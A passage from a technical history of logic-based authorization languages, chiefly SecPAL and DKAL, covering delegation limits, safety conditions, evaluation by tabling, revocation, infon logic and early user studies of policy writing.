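| Alice says friend(frank) | 3 | Alice's delegation, which accepts length 2 |

The count goes wrong in the third row. In Li and colleagues' translation, the conditions of a rule may have any length, and the count restarts at 1 for the rule's conclusion. Doris's choice therefore reaches Alice through three delegations, although Alice allowed only two.

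Becker and colleagues report that the same trick works in XrML, an XML language for digital licenses. MPEG, the standards group for audio and video, developed a rights language from XrML, and that language's schema also has an element for limiting delegation depth.

Charlie can write the equivalent statements in SecPAL:

```
Charlie says p is a friend if p is a friend2
Charlie says Doris can say0 p is a friend2
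```

Alice's engine again needs "Charlie says Frank is a friend" with flag 0. Under the cond rule, the conditions must have the same flag as the conclusion, so the engine also needs "Charlie says Frank is a friend2" with flag 0. That fact comes from Doris, and the can say rule can only produce it with flag ∞. Adding a third or fourth predicate in between would not help Charlie, because each rule passes the 0 to its conditions.

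Becker and colleagues prove that whatever a principal says with flag 0 depends only on assertions that principal issued. Becker later built this into the rule for `can say0`, so the engine uses only Bob's assertions to check whether Bob says something. In *Distributed Knowledge Authorization Language*, which presents their own language, DKAL, Gurevich and Neeman (2007) agree that SecPAL's rules prevent anyone from circumventing the limit.

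This protection also blocks some legitimate rules. BankB's rule about good credit relied on statements from card companies, and in Delegation Logic it would work even if ShopA had given BankB a depth of 1. Under `can say0`, ShopA could derive nothing from BankB's rule, because part of the evidence comes from the card companies. ShopA would have to use `can say∞`, or BankB would have to check the cards itself and sign the result. No rule can stop Charlie from asking Doris privately and signing her choice, although Charlie would then be responsible for it.

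Becker and colleagues thought the same guarantee would be much harder to give if the flag could be any integer, so they saw no easy way to fix XrML or Delegation Logic.

### Limiting who may take part

SPKI's designers were right that a depth limit does not restrict who receives a permission. Suppose Alice accepts a chain of any length, provided that everyone Bob or a later delegator brings into it has an email address at the company Fabrikam:

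```
1  Alice says Bob is a delegator
2  Alice says p can say0 q is a friend if p is a delegator
3  Alice says p can say0 q is a delegator
       if p is a delegator, q has email e, e matches *@fabrikam.com
```

Bob signs an assertion that Carol is a delegator. If Alice's assertions include Carol's Fabrikam address, the engine derives from assertion 3 that Alice also says Carol is a delegator. Carol can then name friends under assertion 2, or appoint another delegator whose address is suitable.

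Every `can say` here has flag 0, yet the chain can grow indefinitely because each new delegator gets authority from Alice's own assertions, which include the email check. If assertion 2 used `can say∞`, Carol could let an outsider choose friends without any check. The guarantee also requires that Alice has no other assertions about friends or delegators, and that her information about email addresses is reliable.

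Li and colleagues had proposed another way to limit the width of delegation in Delegation Logic. Alice creates a temporary key that delegates access, with depth 1, only to members of a certain organization. She accepts a delegation only if both Bob and this key support it. But renaming defeats this scheme as well. If David is a member, he can derive the access from a second predicate and delegate that predicate to an outsider. The result counts as David's direct statement, with length 1, so the temporary key supports it. This bears out the claim by Becker and colleagues that Delegation Logic cannot enforce a limit on width.

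### Constraints that wait for values

The constraint `f ≼ d` compares two variables, and so does `t2 - t1 ≤ 8 hours`, which a policy can use to let STS issue access tickets lasting at most eight hours. Li and Mitchell had excluded such conditions to keep evaluation tractable, and Cassandra restricted its constraints in another way. Both designs let an engine combine conditions on variables that don't have values yet. The engine then has to check whether the conditions can hold together, which can be very hard or even undecidable.

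Becker and colleagues observed that policies use many kinds of constraints, but that their variables have values by the time the engine must check them. If STS issues a ticket from 9:00 to 15:00, checking the eight-hour limit takes one subtraction. SecPAL therefore permits any constraint that a program can check in polynomial time once all its variables have values. The restrictions apply to the form of an assertion instead. An assertion is safe under these conditions:

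- No fact after `if` contains `can say`.
- Every variable in the constraint also occurs elsewhere in the assertion.
- If the fact before `if` does not contain `can say`, each of its variables also occurs in a fact after `if`.

The last condition is Datalog's usual safety condition with an exception for delegation. The ticket policy relies on this exception:

```
FileServer says STS can say∞ p has access from t1 till t2
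    if t2 - t1 ≤ 8 hours
```

The values of p, t1 and t2 come from a ticket from STS, not from any fact after `if`. The engine uses this assertion only together with such a ticket. STS can also let a second token server issue tickets, and STS can add its own condition, such as an earliest start date. The eight-hour limit still applies to the second server's tickets.

Constraints can also call functions. For example, Alice can trust anyone for whom three trusted people vouch, using a function that checks a list for duplicates to make sure the three are different people. RT needed a special operator for such policies.

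The safety conditions exclude some natural statements. A server cannot issue `FileServer says p can read Foo` to let everyone read a file, because nothing gives p a value. It has to add a condition such as `p is a user`, and could let people declare themselves users. An assertion that Alice can read every file whose path begins with `/docs/` is unsafe for the same reason. The policy author can instead let Alice read `/docs/` and compare the paths in the query.

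Becker's 2009 report relaxes this by letting policy writers declare some arguments as inputs. If the file in `can read` is an input, `Admin says Bob can read f` is safe, because every query has to name a file. But the engine then can't list the files Bob may read. Becker and Mackay (2011) applied the same idea to Datalog-based policy languages in general, to add further features to them.

### "Not" in queries only

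An assertion can negate constraints, which the engine only has to compute, but it can't negate facts. Only authorization queries can do that. They combine facts and constraints with "and", "or", "not" and "there exists". Here, too, "not" means negation as failure.

SecPAL's negation is stratified into two fixed layers, assertions and queries, because assertions never depend on queries. Nobody has to number the predicates or examine all the rules together. The need to examine all the rules together had made stratification difficult across organizations. Credentials from outside are assertions, so they cannot introduce a negated fact, and each service writes its own queries.

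A service keeps these queries in an authorization query table, which maps the name of each operation to a query. The resource guard, SecPAL's reference monitor, calls the operation by name, so an administrator can change the query without changing the guard's code. A file server's table could contain this entry:

```
check-access(p):
    FileServer says p has access from a till b,  a ≤ time ≤ b,
    not exists c, d:
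        (FileServer says p has no access from c till d,  c ≤ time ≤ d)
```

Suppose one assertion gives Alice access from March 1 till March 31, and another states that she has no access from March 10 till March 12. On March 11 both assertions hold, and the server refuses access because the prohibition takes priority, a rule known as deny-overrides. The assertions don't contradict each other, because `has no access` is just another verb phrase, and only the query gives it priority. Becker and colleagues recommend using prohibitions sparingly because they make policies harder to understand.

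Queries also have a safety condition. The engine works from left to right, and every free variable under "not" must have a value before the engine evaluates the "not". In the entry above, the caller supplies p, and "exists" binds c and d. Becker later added a restricted "for all", so that an auditor can ask whether every file Bob may read is free of the label "secret".

The table entries for a payment that needs two different managers look like this:

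```
can-initiate(r, pay):
    Bank says r is a manager,
    not exists x: (Bank says x has initiated pay)

can-authorize(r, pay):
    Bank says r is a manager,
    Bank says x has initiated pay,
    x ≠ r
```

When Alice initiates a payment, the guard adds `Bank says Alice has initiated pay1` to the bank's assertions. Bob can now authorize the payment, but Alice can't. The second query has no "not", but it depends on the "not" in the first query. If Alice and Bob could both initiate the same payment, each could authorize it by naming the other as the initiator.

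*SecPAL* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2006), the technical report that preceded the conference paper, put the "not" in the authorization query instead. A manager could authorize any payment that they had not initiated, even one that nobody had initiated. In both versions, the guard's code records the initiation, whereas SMP and DynPAL put such updates in the rules.

Moving "not" into queries makes the meaning of a policy clear, but a visitor could still gain access by withholding a statement that forbids it. The server therefore has to store or fetch any statement that its queries negate.

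### The translation into Datalog

The three rules define SecPAL, but the engine evaluates a translation into Datalog with constraints. As in Binder, the issuer becomes an argument of each predicate, and SecPAL adds another argument for the flag. For example, these three assertions let Alice run her command on the cluster:

```
STS says Alice is a researcher
Cluster says STS can say0 p is a researcher
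Cluster says p can execute dbgrep if p is a researcher
```

Without the extra clauses for `can act as`, and with `inf` for ∞, the translation is:

```
researcher(sts, K, alice).
can_say0_researcher(cluster, K, sts, P).
researcher(cluster, inf, P) :- researcher(Y, 0, P),
                               can_say0_researcher(cluster, inf, Y, P).
can_execute(cluster, K, P, dbgrep) :- researcher(cluster, K, P).
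```

K can be either flag. The assertion about STS produces two clauses, one that states the delegation and one that applies it. With STS as Y, the engine derives `researcher(cluster, inf, alice)` and then `can_execute(cluster, inf, alice, dbgrep)`. The clause that applies the delegation is also the defense against renaming, because its head always contains `inf` and so a delegated fact never has flag 0.

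The second clause would be unsafe in plain Datalog because nothing in it restricts P. It works here because the engine evaluates `researcher(Y, 0, P)` first, so P already has a value when the engine reaches the delegation.

A nested `can say` becomes a separate predicate with more arguments, and each level of nesting adds a clause. DeTreville had expected nested quotation to make Binder undecidable. SecPAL avoids this problem because, as Gurevich and Neeman explain, the nesting depth is finite in any given policy and can only decrease during a deduction. The engine therefore never builds ever longer terms.

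Becker and colleagues proved that the translation is sound and complete. Soundness means that every fact the Datalog program derives also follows from SecPAL's three rules, with the same flag. Completeness means that the program derives every fact that follows from those rules, so nobody with sufficient credentials is denied access.

They also proved that evaluating a safe query over safe assertions always ends with a finite set of answers. Evaluation takes time polynomial in the number of unconditional assertions and the length of their constants. The proof in the 2006 report bounds the number of steps for a single Datalog question by 4*C*^(*M*+*V*)*N*, where *C* is the number of constants and *N* the number of clauses. *M* and *V* are the largest numbers of variables in the head and body of any clause. As in RT, a credential with many variables can raise the exponent.

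### Why Prolog can loop and tabling does not

Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, also works top-down, so it can loop on these programs, as in the earlier search for Zoe. Suppose Alice lets Bob choose her friends with `can say∞`, and Bob names Eve:

```
1  can_say_friend(alice, K, bob, P).
2  friend(alice, inf, P) :- friend(Y, inf, P),
                            can_say_friend(alice, inf, Y, P).
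3  friend(bob, K, eve).
```

To answer `friend(alice, inf, eve)`, Prolog applies clause 2, which leads to the query `friend(Y, inf, eve)`, meaning "who says that Eve is a friend?" Prolog tries clauses in order, so it applies clause 2 again, with Alice as Y, gets the same query, and never reaches clause 3.

Moving clause 3 above clause 2 would let Prolog find the answer for Eve. But a query about Mallory, whom nobody has named, would still run forever instead of ending in a refusal. Exploring all branches in parallel wouldn't make that query end either, because the search tree is infinite.

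SecPAL's engine uses tabling, which means that it stores every question with the answers found so far. For Eve, it proceeds like this:

1. It stores `friend(alice, inf, eve)`. Clause 2 leads to `friend(Y, inf, eve)`, which is new, so the engine stores that as well.
2. For the new question, clause 2 leads to `friend(Y, inf, eve)` again. The table already contains it, so the engine leaves this branch waiting and tries clause 3.
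3. Clause 3 gives the answer Bob, which the engine passes to both places that need it. Clause 1 confirms that Alice lets Bob choose, so Alice says Eve is a friend.
4. This makes Alice another answer to "who says that Eve is a friend?" The engine tries it in the waiting branches, but Alice has not delegated to herself, so nothing new follows and the evaluation ends.

For Mallory, the table never gains an answer, so the engine denies the request. Evaluation always terminates because, as in plain Datalog, there are only finitely many possible questions and answers.

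Becker and colleagues chose this method over bottom-up evaluation because each request can come with different credentials, and a bottom-up engine would have to compute a new fixed point every time. The table also records how the engine found each answer, so the engine can reconstruct a proof in terms of SecPAL's three rules. This helps policy authors trace an unexpected decision.

Termination does require a limit on the assertions. In Becker's 2009 report, the engine can fetch assertions from a large database during evaluation, and the set of assertions can be infinite. If it contained "A says p(*i*) if p(*i* + 1)" for every number *i*, a query about p(0) would lead to p(1), then p(2), and so on, and evaluation would never terminate. Becker therefore added a condition that only finitely many assertions may be relevant to any one query.

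### Revocation

SecPAL can express expiry dates with ordinary constraints. A university can sign a statement that Alice is a student until December 31, 2007, and add the condition that this date has not passed. It can also leave the condition out so that each shop applies its own. A shop might accept only dates less than a year ahead.

If Alice drops out in March, the university has to withdraw the credential early. The 2006 report gives every assertion an identifier, which its issuer can revoke:

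```
University says University revokes 4711 if time > 15 March 2007
```

The issuer can delegate this power with `can say`, for instance to a registrar. Before evaluating a query, a service applies the three rules to the revocation assertions and deletes every assertion whose issuer has revoked it, directly or through a delegate. Strangers cannot cancel Alice's credential, because their revocations affect only assertions they issued. If someone steals the university's signing key, the university must rely on existing systems for revoking keys.

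In SecPAL, nobody can revoke a revocation, so a university that revokes a credential by mistake has to issue a new one. If revocations could be revoked, two of them could cancel each other, like the two rules about Kim. Becker and colleagues knew that stratification or well-founded semantics could resolve such cases, but thought both were too complicated for users in practice.

Revocation is also an exception to the monotonicity of assertions, so a shop cannot rely on Alice to present a revocation and must ask the university or the registrar.

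## DKAL: who knows what, and who told them, 2007 to 2012

SecPAL's engine applies its rules to a single set of assertions. "Alice says" means that Alice has told the engine something, and the engine may combine her statement with anything anyone else has told it. In the fall of 2006, when SecPAL appeared, Yuri Gurevich of Microsoft Research and Itay Neeman of UCLA set out to extend it. They ended up designing a separate language, the Distributed-Knowledge Authorization Language (DKAL), in which each principal has its own policy, draws its own conclusions and sends messages to others. Over the next six years, DKAL's designers rebuilt it several times.

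### What a shared pool gives away

In *DKAL* (2008), Gurevich and Neeman use a story about an intelligence agency to show what can go wrong in SecPAL. Bob, a receptionist, controls visitor parking spot 97 and wants to find out who the secret agents are.

```
SpecialOperations says John Doe is a secret agent
Bob says SpecialOperations can say∞ p is a secret agent
Bob says p can park in spot 97 if p is a secret agent
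```

Bob doesn't dare ask for a list of agents, so he asks who can park in spot 97. The engine derives that Bob says John Doe is a secret agent, then that John Doe can park there, and returns Doe's name. Gurevich and Neeman say that Binder, Delegation Logic and RT carry a similar risk. An implementation can try to separate confidential facts from public ones, but a permission may depend on both. Cassandra accepts no conditional statements from outsiders, which blocks Bob's attack but also rules out harmless policies.

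DKAL instead gives every message a recipient. In another example, the online store Chux lets customers with a perfect payment record download an article before their money arrives:

```
Accounts: (Alice has rating Perfect) to Chux
Chux: Accounts is trusted on a has rating e
Chux: (a can download s) to a
    if a authorized $k to Chux for s, a has rating Perfect, price(s) = k
```

Alice receives the permission but not the rating. She could declare that she trusts Accounts on ratings, as Bob did with Special Operations, but she still wouldn't learn the rating, because Accounts told only Chux. Even with this targeting, a customer who learned Chux's rule could work out their own rating from an immediate permission.

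### Being told and knowing

Chux's message doesn't settle whether Alice may download the article. A principal in DKAL knows a statement if it can derive the statement from its own policy and the messages it has received. From Chux's message, Alice learns only that Chux said she can download it. She trusts Best, the publisher that owns the copyright, and Best has told her that it trusts Chux. With P for "Alice can download Article", her knowledge grows like this:

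```
1  Chux said P                                 message from Chux
2  Best is trusted on P                        Alice's own policy
3  Best said (Chux is trusted on P)            message from Best
4  Best is trusted on (Chux is trusted on P)   from 2, by the delegation rule
5  Chux is trusted on P                        from 3 and 4
6  P                                           from 1 and 5
```

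Trust in DKAL includes the right to delegate it, so step 4 follows. To express trust without that right, Gurevich and Neeman adopted SecPAL's flag 0 and SecPAL's defense against renamed predicates.

Statements such as the one in step 3 contain other statements, and DKAL lets principals nest quotations too. Binder allowed only one level. Suppose Chux gives a discount to employees of the company Fabricam and uses a server, Crypto, to check signatures:

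```
Chux: Crypto is trusted on (r said q is an employee of r)
Chux: Fabricam is trusted on q is an employee of Fabricam
Chux: q can take the discount if q is an employee of Fabricam
```

Crypto reports, "Fabricam said Chris is an employee of Fabricam." Chux uses its first rule to accept the report and its second to accept what Fabricam said. Without nested quotation, Chux could trust Crypto to say who works at Fabricam, and Crypto could trust Fabricam on the same question. Chris would get the same discount, but part of Chux's policy would be on Crypto's server, and changing that part could mean changing Crypto.

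*Evidential Authorization* (Blass, Gurevich and colleagues, 2011) explains that SecPAL does not need such reports because its engine already has Fabricam's signed statement. The reports become useful once each principal reasons separately, for example when the secretary of a committee confirms how two absent members voted.

### The first version: functions that still terminate

DKAL treats `said` as a function so that it can build "Crypto said Fabricam said ..." from smaller statements. Plain Datalog doesn't allow functions, so the first DKAL used existential fixed-point logic. This is first-order logic with "there exists" but without "for all", extended with recursive definitions that produce a least fixed point. Blass and Gurevich showed that this logic has the same expressive power as a "liberal Datalog" that permits functions.

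Gurevich and Neeman call a piece of information an infon. They order infons by content, so that x ≤ y means that y contains at least the information in x. Whoever knows y then also knows x. A perfect version of this order would be undecidable, so a fixed list of "house rules" approximates it. Three of them are:

```
x                                ≤  (p said x) + (p is trusted on x)
p is trusted on (q is trusted on x)  ≤  (p is trusted on x) + (q exists)
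p said x                         ≤  p said y      if x ≤ y
```

The plus sign combines two infons. The top rule gave steps 5 and 6 of Alice's derivation, and the middle one gave step 4. The last rule makes every consequence also hold inside quotations nested to any depth, so if Bob said y, he also counts as having said whatever follows from y.

Two restrictions make evaluation terminate. Variables in a policy can stand for principals, files or dates, but never for infons. DKAL also adds a hidden condition to each assertion, requiring its owner to know that the value of every variable except a message's recipient exists. The owner knows that a value exists only if the value occurs in something the owner knows. Gurevich and Neeman call this a semantic safety condition because it limits the values rather than the form of the rule. A file server can therefore state `p can read Foo`, which SecPAL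 rejects as unsafe, and p will range over the principals the server has encountered.

The house rules do have variables for infons, so Gurevich and Neeman needed a long proof that only finitely many infons can matter to a query. Answering a query takes time bounded by a polynomial in *n*^(δ+1+*w*), where *n* is the combined length of the policy and query, δ is the greatest quotation depth, and *w* is the largest number of variables in any assertion or in the query.

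Gurevich and Neeman also translated SecPAL into a version of DKAL in which principals broadcast everything they know. This version derives everything SecPAL does, but it also grants some requests that SecPAL refuses. They count this as an advantage, since "more justified requests get positive answers". An administrator moving a working policy from SecPAL to DKAL might disagree. Removing two delegation rules makes the results match.

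### The 2009 rebuild: trust as an implication

In the first version of DKAL, the sender of a message had to check its conditions. In *DKAL 2*, Gurevich and Neeman (2009) wanted conditions that the recipient checks. For example, parents might leave money to their son in a will, provided he gets a college degree. The executors, who receive the instruction, have to check for the degree because the parents have died.

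An organization of publishers could send this message:

```
Publishers to Alice:
    [Alice may play Song <- c is a licensed seller, c said Alice may play Song]
```

The publishers leave the variable c open, and Alice fills in the name of her seller, Chux. Similarly, a licensing bureau can confirm Chux's license on the condition that the date is before January 1, 2012, and leave Alice to check the date.

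Such messages required a new kind of infon, x → y, meaning "y, given x". Gurevich and Neeman then found that combination and "given" behave exactly like "and" and "if-then" in intuitionistic logic, a well-studied logic that accepts only constructive proofs. They rebuilt DKAL on this infon logic, and trust no longer had to be a basic notion:

```
p is trusted on saying x   =   (p said x) → x
```

Abadi and colleagues had defined "controls" in the same way in 1993. With this definition, the house rule for applying trust is just the step from "p said x" and "if p said x, then x" to x. Gurevich and Neeman could prove the properties they had previously postulated, and dropped all the house rules. Delegation now also needs the premise that p confirms what q says on the subject.

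The rebuilt language distinguishes `said` from `implied`. If Alice tells Bob that Charlie, a visitor, can read a letter, Bob learns that Alice said so. If she adds the condition that Charlie has signed a nondisclosure agreement, Bob learns that, if Charlie has signed, Alice *implied* that he can read it. Trusting what someone implies is a stronger commitment than trusting what they say, because conditional messages make a new attack possible.

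Suppose Chux lets customers play a song if they have implied that they agree to buy it and a certification company has said they are in good standing. Bob is in good standing and wants to know whether Alice is, so he sends Chux the message "Bob agrees to buy Song, provided the company said Alice is in good standing." If Chux accepts the message, Bob can play the song only if Chux has the company's statement about Alice. Targeting had closed the leak in the parking example, but conditional messages opened a similar one. DKAL 2 therefore has filters, which specify the messages a principal accepts. Chux can prevent the leak by accepting only unconditional agreements to buy.

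### Primal infon logic and its weaker "if"

Deciding whether a statement follows in full infon logic is PSPACE-complete, even without variables. To prove x → y, an engine assumes x and tries to derive y, which may require proving another implication under further assumptions. The search can involve very many combinations of assumptions.

Primal infon logic removes these temporary assumptions. An engine may conclude x → y only if it has already derived y. Gurevich and Neeman (2011), in *Logic of Infons*, give two uses for this seemingly pointless inference. A principal that knows y may want to tell someone only x → y, and another rule may have x → y as its condition.

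Primal logic mainly lacks the ability to reason about cases that haven't arisen. In the song example, Alice trusts the publishers on what they imply. In full infon logic, she can combine this with their message and conclude that, if Chux is licensed, she can trust Chux on whether she may play the song. In primal logic, she can't chain the two implications, but once she knows that Chux is licensed and has given permission, she can still conclude that she may play it. The limitation therefore matters more to someone analyzing a policy than to a guard deciding a request. Cotrini and Gurevich (2013) call the failure to chain implications the most obvious limitation of the basic logic.

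In return, evaluation becomes very fast if the statements contain no variables, or are "ground". If a query follows at all, it has a derivation that uses only components of the hypotheses and the query, and the number of components is at most proportional to the length of the input. The engine links identical components, marks the hypotheses as proved, and applies a few rules:

- If x and x → y are marked, mark y.
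- If x ∧ y is marked, mark x and y. If x and y are both marked, mark x ∧ y.
- If y is marked, mark every x → y in the input.

The same rules apply inside quotations. The engine never removes a mark. With the right links between components, its total work is proportional to the length of the input.

Gurevich and Neeman's linear-time result for the logic with both `said` and `implied` requires a fixed limit on quotation depth. They report that depth 2 was enough for most purposes. Without a limit, the best result came from Baskar, Naldurg and colleagues, whose algorithm in *Primal Infon Logic* (2013) takes time proportional to the cube of the number of components. They also note that the logic without `implied` takes linear time, and that DKAL had switched to it. DKAL's designers had actually dropped the original `said` and renamed `implied` to `said`, so the defense against attacks like Bob's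 depended on the recipient's rules for accepting messages.

### SecPAL inside primal logic

Depth 2 is also enough for SecPAL, apart from `can act as`. Gurevich and Neeman translate it as follows:

| SecPAL | Primal infon logic |
|---|---|
| `e can say0 f` | (e said f) → f |
| `e can say∞ f` | (e implied f) → f |
| `A says f if f1, ..., fn, c` | A said ((f1 ∧ ... ∧ fn ∧ c) → f) |

Their embedding theorem states that if SecPAL derives "A says f" with flag 0, primal logic derives "A said f", and if SecPAL derives it with flag ∞, primal logic derives "A implied f". The theorem requires two additional axioms, which recreate SecPAL's shared pool by making every principal repeat whatever any other principal says or implies. As before, the converse does not hold.

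Gurevich and Neeman also adapted their algorithm to answer ground SecPAL queries over ground assertions in linear time. But real policies have variables, and replacing them with constants can make a policy enormous. The file server's delegation rule in the SecPAL example has four variables, so with 100 constants it has up to 100 million ground instances.

### Variables, and back to Datalog

Bjørner, de Caso and Gurevich (2012), in *From Primal Infon Logic with Individual Variables to Datalog*, avoid writing out all these instances. They show that a derivation needs only constants from the hypotheses and the query, and only instances of their components. A Datalog predicate can therefore represent each component, with the component's variables as its arguments. Suppose Alice's friends are whoever she says they are, and she has named Bob:

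```
(Alice said friend(x)) → friend(x)
Alice said friend(bob)
```

If `s` stands for "Alice said friend(x)", `f` for "friend(x)" and `t` for the whole implication, a simple translation is:

```
t(X).
s(bob).
f(X) :- s(X), t(X).
t(X) :- f(X).
```

The variable X ranges only over constants in the input. The third rule derives `f(bob)`, and the last rule expresses the weakened implication. The published reduction is more compact because it merges components that cover the same statements.

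DKAL allows unlimited quotation, which DeTreville had expected to make Binder undecidable. DKAL remains decidable because its variables never stand for whole statements and only the quotations in the input matter. Nobody can write a single rule stating that B repeats whatever A says, so reports of reports cannot grow forever.

In *An Introduction to DKAL*, Blass, de Caso and Gurevich (2012) point out that Datalog is a fragment of primal logic that lacks quotation and several of the rules. They report that primal logic with variables takes exponential time in the worst case but works efficiently in practice. DKAL's designers had left Datalog to gain nested statements, but were eventually able to translate those statements back into Datalog.

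### Messages that carry their own proof

*Evidential Authorization* presents Evidential DKAL, a version of the language in which every message comes with a justification. A's signature is enough to justify "A said x" or a conditional statement that A implied x. Any other statement needs a derivation from signed statements, and the recipient checks that derivation before accepting the statement.

Blass and colleagues apply DKAL to a clinical trial of a new drug. Org1 organizes the trial and hires hospitals, including Site1, which assigns patients to a physician, Phys1. The patients' records are in the cloud, and a key manager releases the keys to them. The key manager should store as little as possible, so that a bribed technician or a court order can't expose much. It knows who organizes each trial, but may not know of Site1.

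Suppose Org1 has given Site1 patients 1 to 100, Site1 has given Phys1 patients 1 to 20, and Phys1 needs the record of patient 10:

```
1  if 1 ≤ N ≤ 100 and Site1 implied PERSON may read record N,
   then Org1 implied PERSON may read record N                   signed by Org1
2  if 1 ≤ N ≤ 20, then Site1 implied Phys1 may read record N     signed by Site1
3  Site1 implied Phys1 may read record 10                       from 2
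4  Org1 implied Phys1 may read record 10                        from 1 and 3
```

Phys1 signs a request and sends it with this derivation, including proofs of the arithmetic. The key manager checks the signatures and the steps, then sends the key. If Site1 signed a permission for patient 150, step 4 would fail because Org1's statement covers only patients 1 to 100. The restriction is part of what Org1 signed, so the key manager doesn't need a list of sites and their patients.

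This is close to the client-built proofs that DeTreville had proposed for Binder, and it has similar limits. Signatures and arithmetic can't prove a fact from someone's private database. The scenario also gives the key manager a current revocation list, since a site or physician may lose its rights, but the published rule for releasing keys doesn't use that list.

### Policies that run

In the clinical trial, the order of the messages matters as much as the logic. Earlier systems left this order to ordinary program code, where mistakes are easy to make and hard to find. Jeannin, de Caso and colleagues, in *DKAL⋆*, cite research that found authorization errors in several online payment services. Their language, DKAL⋆, puts the message sequence into the policy, so that the policy is also a program. An online shop W that accepts payments through PayPal, P, has rules like these, slightly simplified:

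```
when c said Buy(i, n)  if the price of i is n
    then with a fresh order number o:
         send c (W said Pay(c, o, i, n)), and log it

when W said Pay(c, o, i, n)  if Paid(c, o, n)
    then send c (W said Confirm(o, i, n))

learn: for all c, o, n:  (P said Paid(c, o, n)) → Paid(c, o, n)
```

The last line expresses W's trust in PayPal as an implication. W confirms an order only if PayPal's statement has the same customer, order number and amount as W's own log entry, so a payment for one order can't cover another. The word `when` deletes the entry after use, so W confirms each order only once.

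Jeannin and colleagues wrote a DKAL interpreter in F⋆, a programming language whose compiler can check proofs about a program. They proved that the interpreter performs only actions the rules permit and, using a standard model of network attacks, that it accepts only authentic messages unless someone has stolen a signing key. They did not prove that it performs every permitted action. As with SD3's proof checker, a remaining bug could make it refuse a permitted action but not perform a forbidden one. The proofs don't show that a policy is sensible. The work also exposed several bugs in the earlier formulation of DKAL, including a serious one in which variables escaped the scope of their quantifiers.

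Jeannin and colleagues tested the language on eight small examples. The shop example, including the customer's and PayPal's policies, took 59 lines, and the clinical trial took 86. The eight examples total 276 lines. The paper reports no running times. One example simulates Turing machines, which shows a drawback of making policies executable. Although the engine can answer each individual question, no algorithm can predict in general what a set of rules will eventually do.

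The version in *An Introduction to DKAL* also let rules add or remove other rules, and it let a principal forget a statement. Forgetting a permission doesn't always revoke it. Suppose a service knows that Bob is an employee and that Bob may read a file. By the weakened implication, it can also learn "if Bob is an employee, he may read the file". If it then forgets that Bob may read the file, it can immediately derive the permission again. Blass and colleagues considered having the service delete everything it had learned from the forgotten statement, but the service would need to keep a log of reasons, and the result could depend on which of several derivations it had recorded.

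There is little evidence from practice. Gurevich and Neeman implemented the first version in Prolog and report, without measurements, that a trial at Microsoft went well. The trial led them to separate small, stable policies from the changing workflow around them. A later implementation used a SQL database engine, and a Microsoft architect, Roy DSouza, explored DKAL for checking compliance when several cloud services work together. In the 2012 implementation, a principal halted if its rules made contradictory changes to its knowledge or policy. If they made contradictory changes to its data, it was unpredictable which change would take effect. Blass and colleagues had written in *Evidential Authorization* that it was about time for logic-based authorization to move from academic labs into industry.

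## Why the languages were little used, and what replaced them, 2005 to 2025

In 2002, DeTreville was unsure whether Binder was too weak or too strong. It couldn't express actions or changing state, and policy writers had to write out every trust relationship, which could make large policies long-winded. But people could also easily use it to build a complex policy that was wrong. DeTreville suggested that specialists use Binder to define a small vocabulary for each application, and that everyone else write policies with those vocabularies. Five years later, SecPAL's designers suspected that organizations rarely used such languages because of their poor usability. None of these designers had tested these concerns with users.

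### What people got wrong

The closest tests come from grid computing, in which institutions share computers and data. In *R-What?*, Brostoff, Sasse and colleagues (2005) built a tool that let scientists write role-based policies. They found that the scientists did not understand what the parts of a policy were or what to include.

In *Expressions of Expertness*, Inglesant, Sasse and colleagues then tried controlled English, a small set of sentence patterns that a program can translate into a policy. One pattern, "I trust David to say who managers are", closely resembles SecPAL's `can say`. Their 17 participants knew computers well but were not security specialists. The task concerned a database of names, birth dates, addresses and postcodes. Clerks could add and change entries, owners could read everything but change nothing, and analysts could see only birth dates and postcodes. An administrator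 named John assigned the roles.

| Task | Average time | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| first task, all 17 participants | 35 min 45 s | 6.6 |
| first task, without two outliers | 26 min 45 s | 5.1 |
| second task, 7 participants | 12 min 36 s | 2.5 |

Fifteen of the 17 participants wrote an accurate policy within 45 minutes and ten attempts. The second task was nearly identical to the first and followed immediately, so their improvement on it may not mean much. The study has no error rate, because participants kept correcting their policies until they worked, and it has no comparison group. Participants also received the intended policy in writing, whereas someone protecting their own data has to work it out first.

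Some mistakes were harmless, such as writing "Owners can read Name", which the program rejected because it required "read from Name". Other mistakes were more fundamental. Several participants treated the whole database as one resource, so they could not give clerks and analysts different rights. Many tried to write John's power to assign roles as an ordinary permission, although the example on the screen showed the correct form twice.

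Controlled English did help with one earlier problem. The system refuses everything that a policy does not permit, and no participant wrote an unnecessary prohibition, though users of the graphical tool had. The near-English syntax also made the simple parts of a policy easy. But delegation, which is what trust management adds to ordinary access control, was still hard, as with John's power to assign roles.

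People may create better policies if they never see the language. In *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2008) asked office workers who should ideally be able to open which doors, then compared the answers with the policies the workers created using either metal keys or Grey, a smartphone system. The policies created with Grey came closer to the ideal. Grey constructed logical proofs in the background, while its users only chose people and doors on a screen.

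### Soutei, the grid and Android phones

Pimlott and Kiselyov adapted Binder for system administrators. Their dialect, Soutei, controlled access to a web service that distributes data to subscribers, according to *Soutei, a Logic-Based Trust-Management System* (2006). Several of their changes guard against mistakes. This Binder rule lets John read a resource:

```
can(Pubkey, resource_r, read) :- pubkey(john, Pubkey).
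```

If the administrator writes `John` with a capital letter, the name becomes a variable, and every registered user can read the resource. Datalog's safety condition does not catch this, because `Pubkey` still gets its value from the rule's body. Soutei therefore marks every variable with a question mark, as in `?Pubkey`. Unlike Binder's check, its compiler also rejects a rule that accepts a statement from `?Y` unless something else in the rule limits who `?Y` can be.

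Soutei can also require two values to be different, which Binder could not. Both values must come from a source that is complete before evaluation starts, such as the details of the request or a list of facts in the policy. A missing remote statement therefore can't turn a refusal into a permission. The project's home page, last updated in March 2010, lists version 2.1 as current.

SecPAL's best-documented trial took place at the University of Virginia, where Humphrey, Park and colleagues added the language to a file-transfer service (*Fine-Grained Access Control for GridFTP using SecPAL*, 2007). The team included Dillaway and LaMacchia, SecPAL's original designers. The university had previously tried a list matching certificates to local accounts, a directory server, and XACML, a standard policy language written in XML. The team found even simple XACML policies hard to write.

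Humphrey and colleagues found that SecPAL could express all six kinds of access they needed, including roles, delegation and one user standing in for another. It was also fast enough. Connecting took 712 milliseconds on average with SecPAL, compared with 653 with the account list. Authorization took about 50 milliseconds, of which SecPAL's engine used 12. Most of the rest was spent collecting attributes, credentials and policies. However, the researchers said they had not shown conclusively that people without security expertise could write and combine SecPAL policies.

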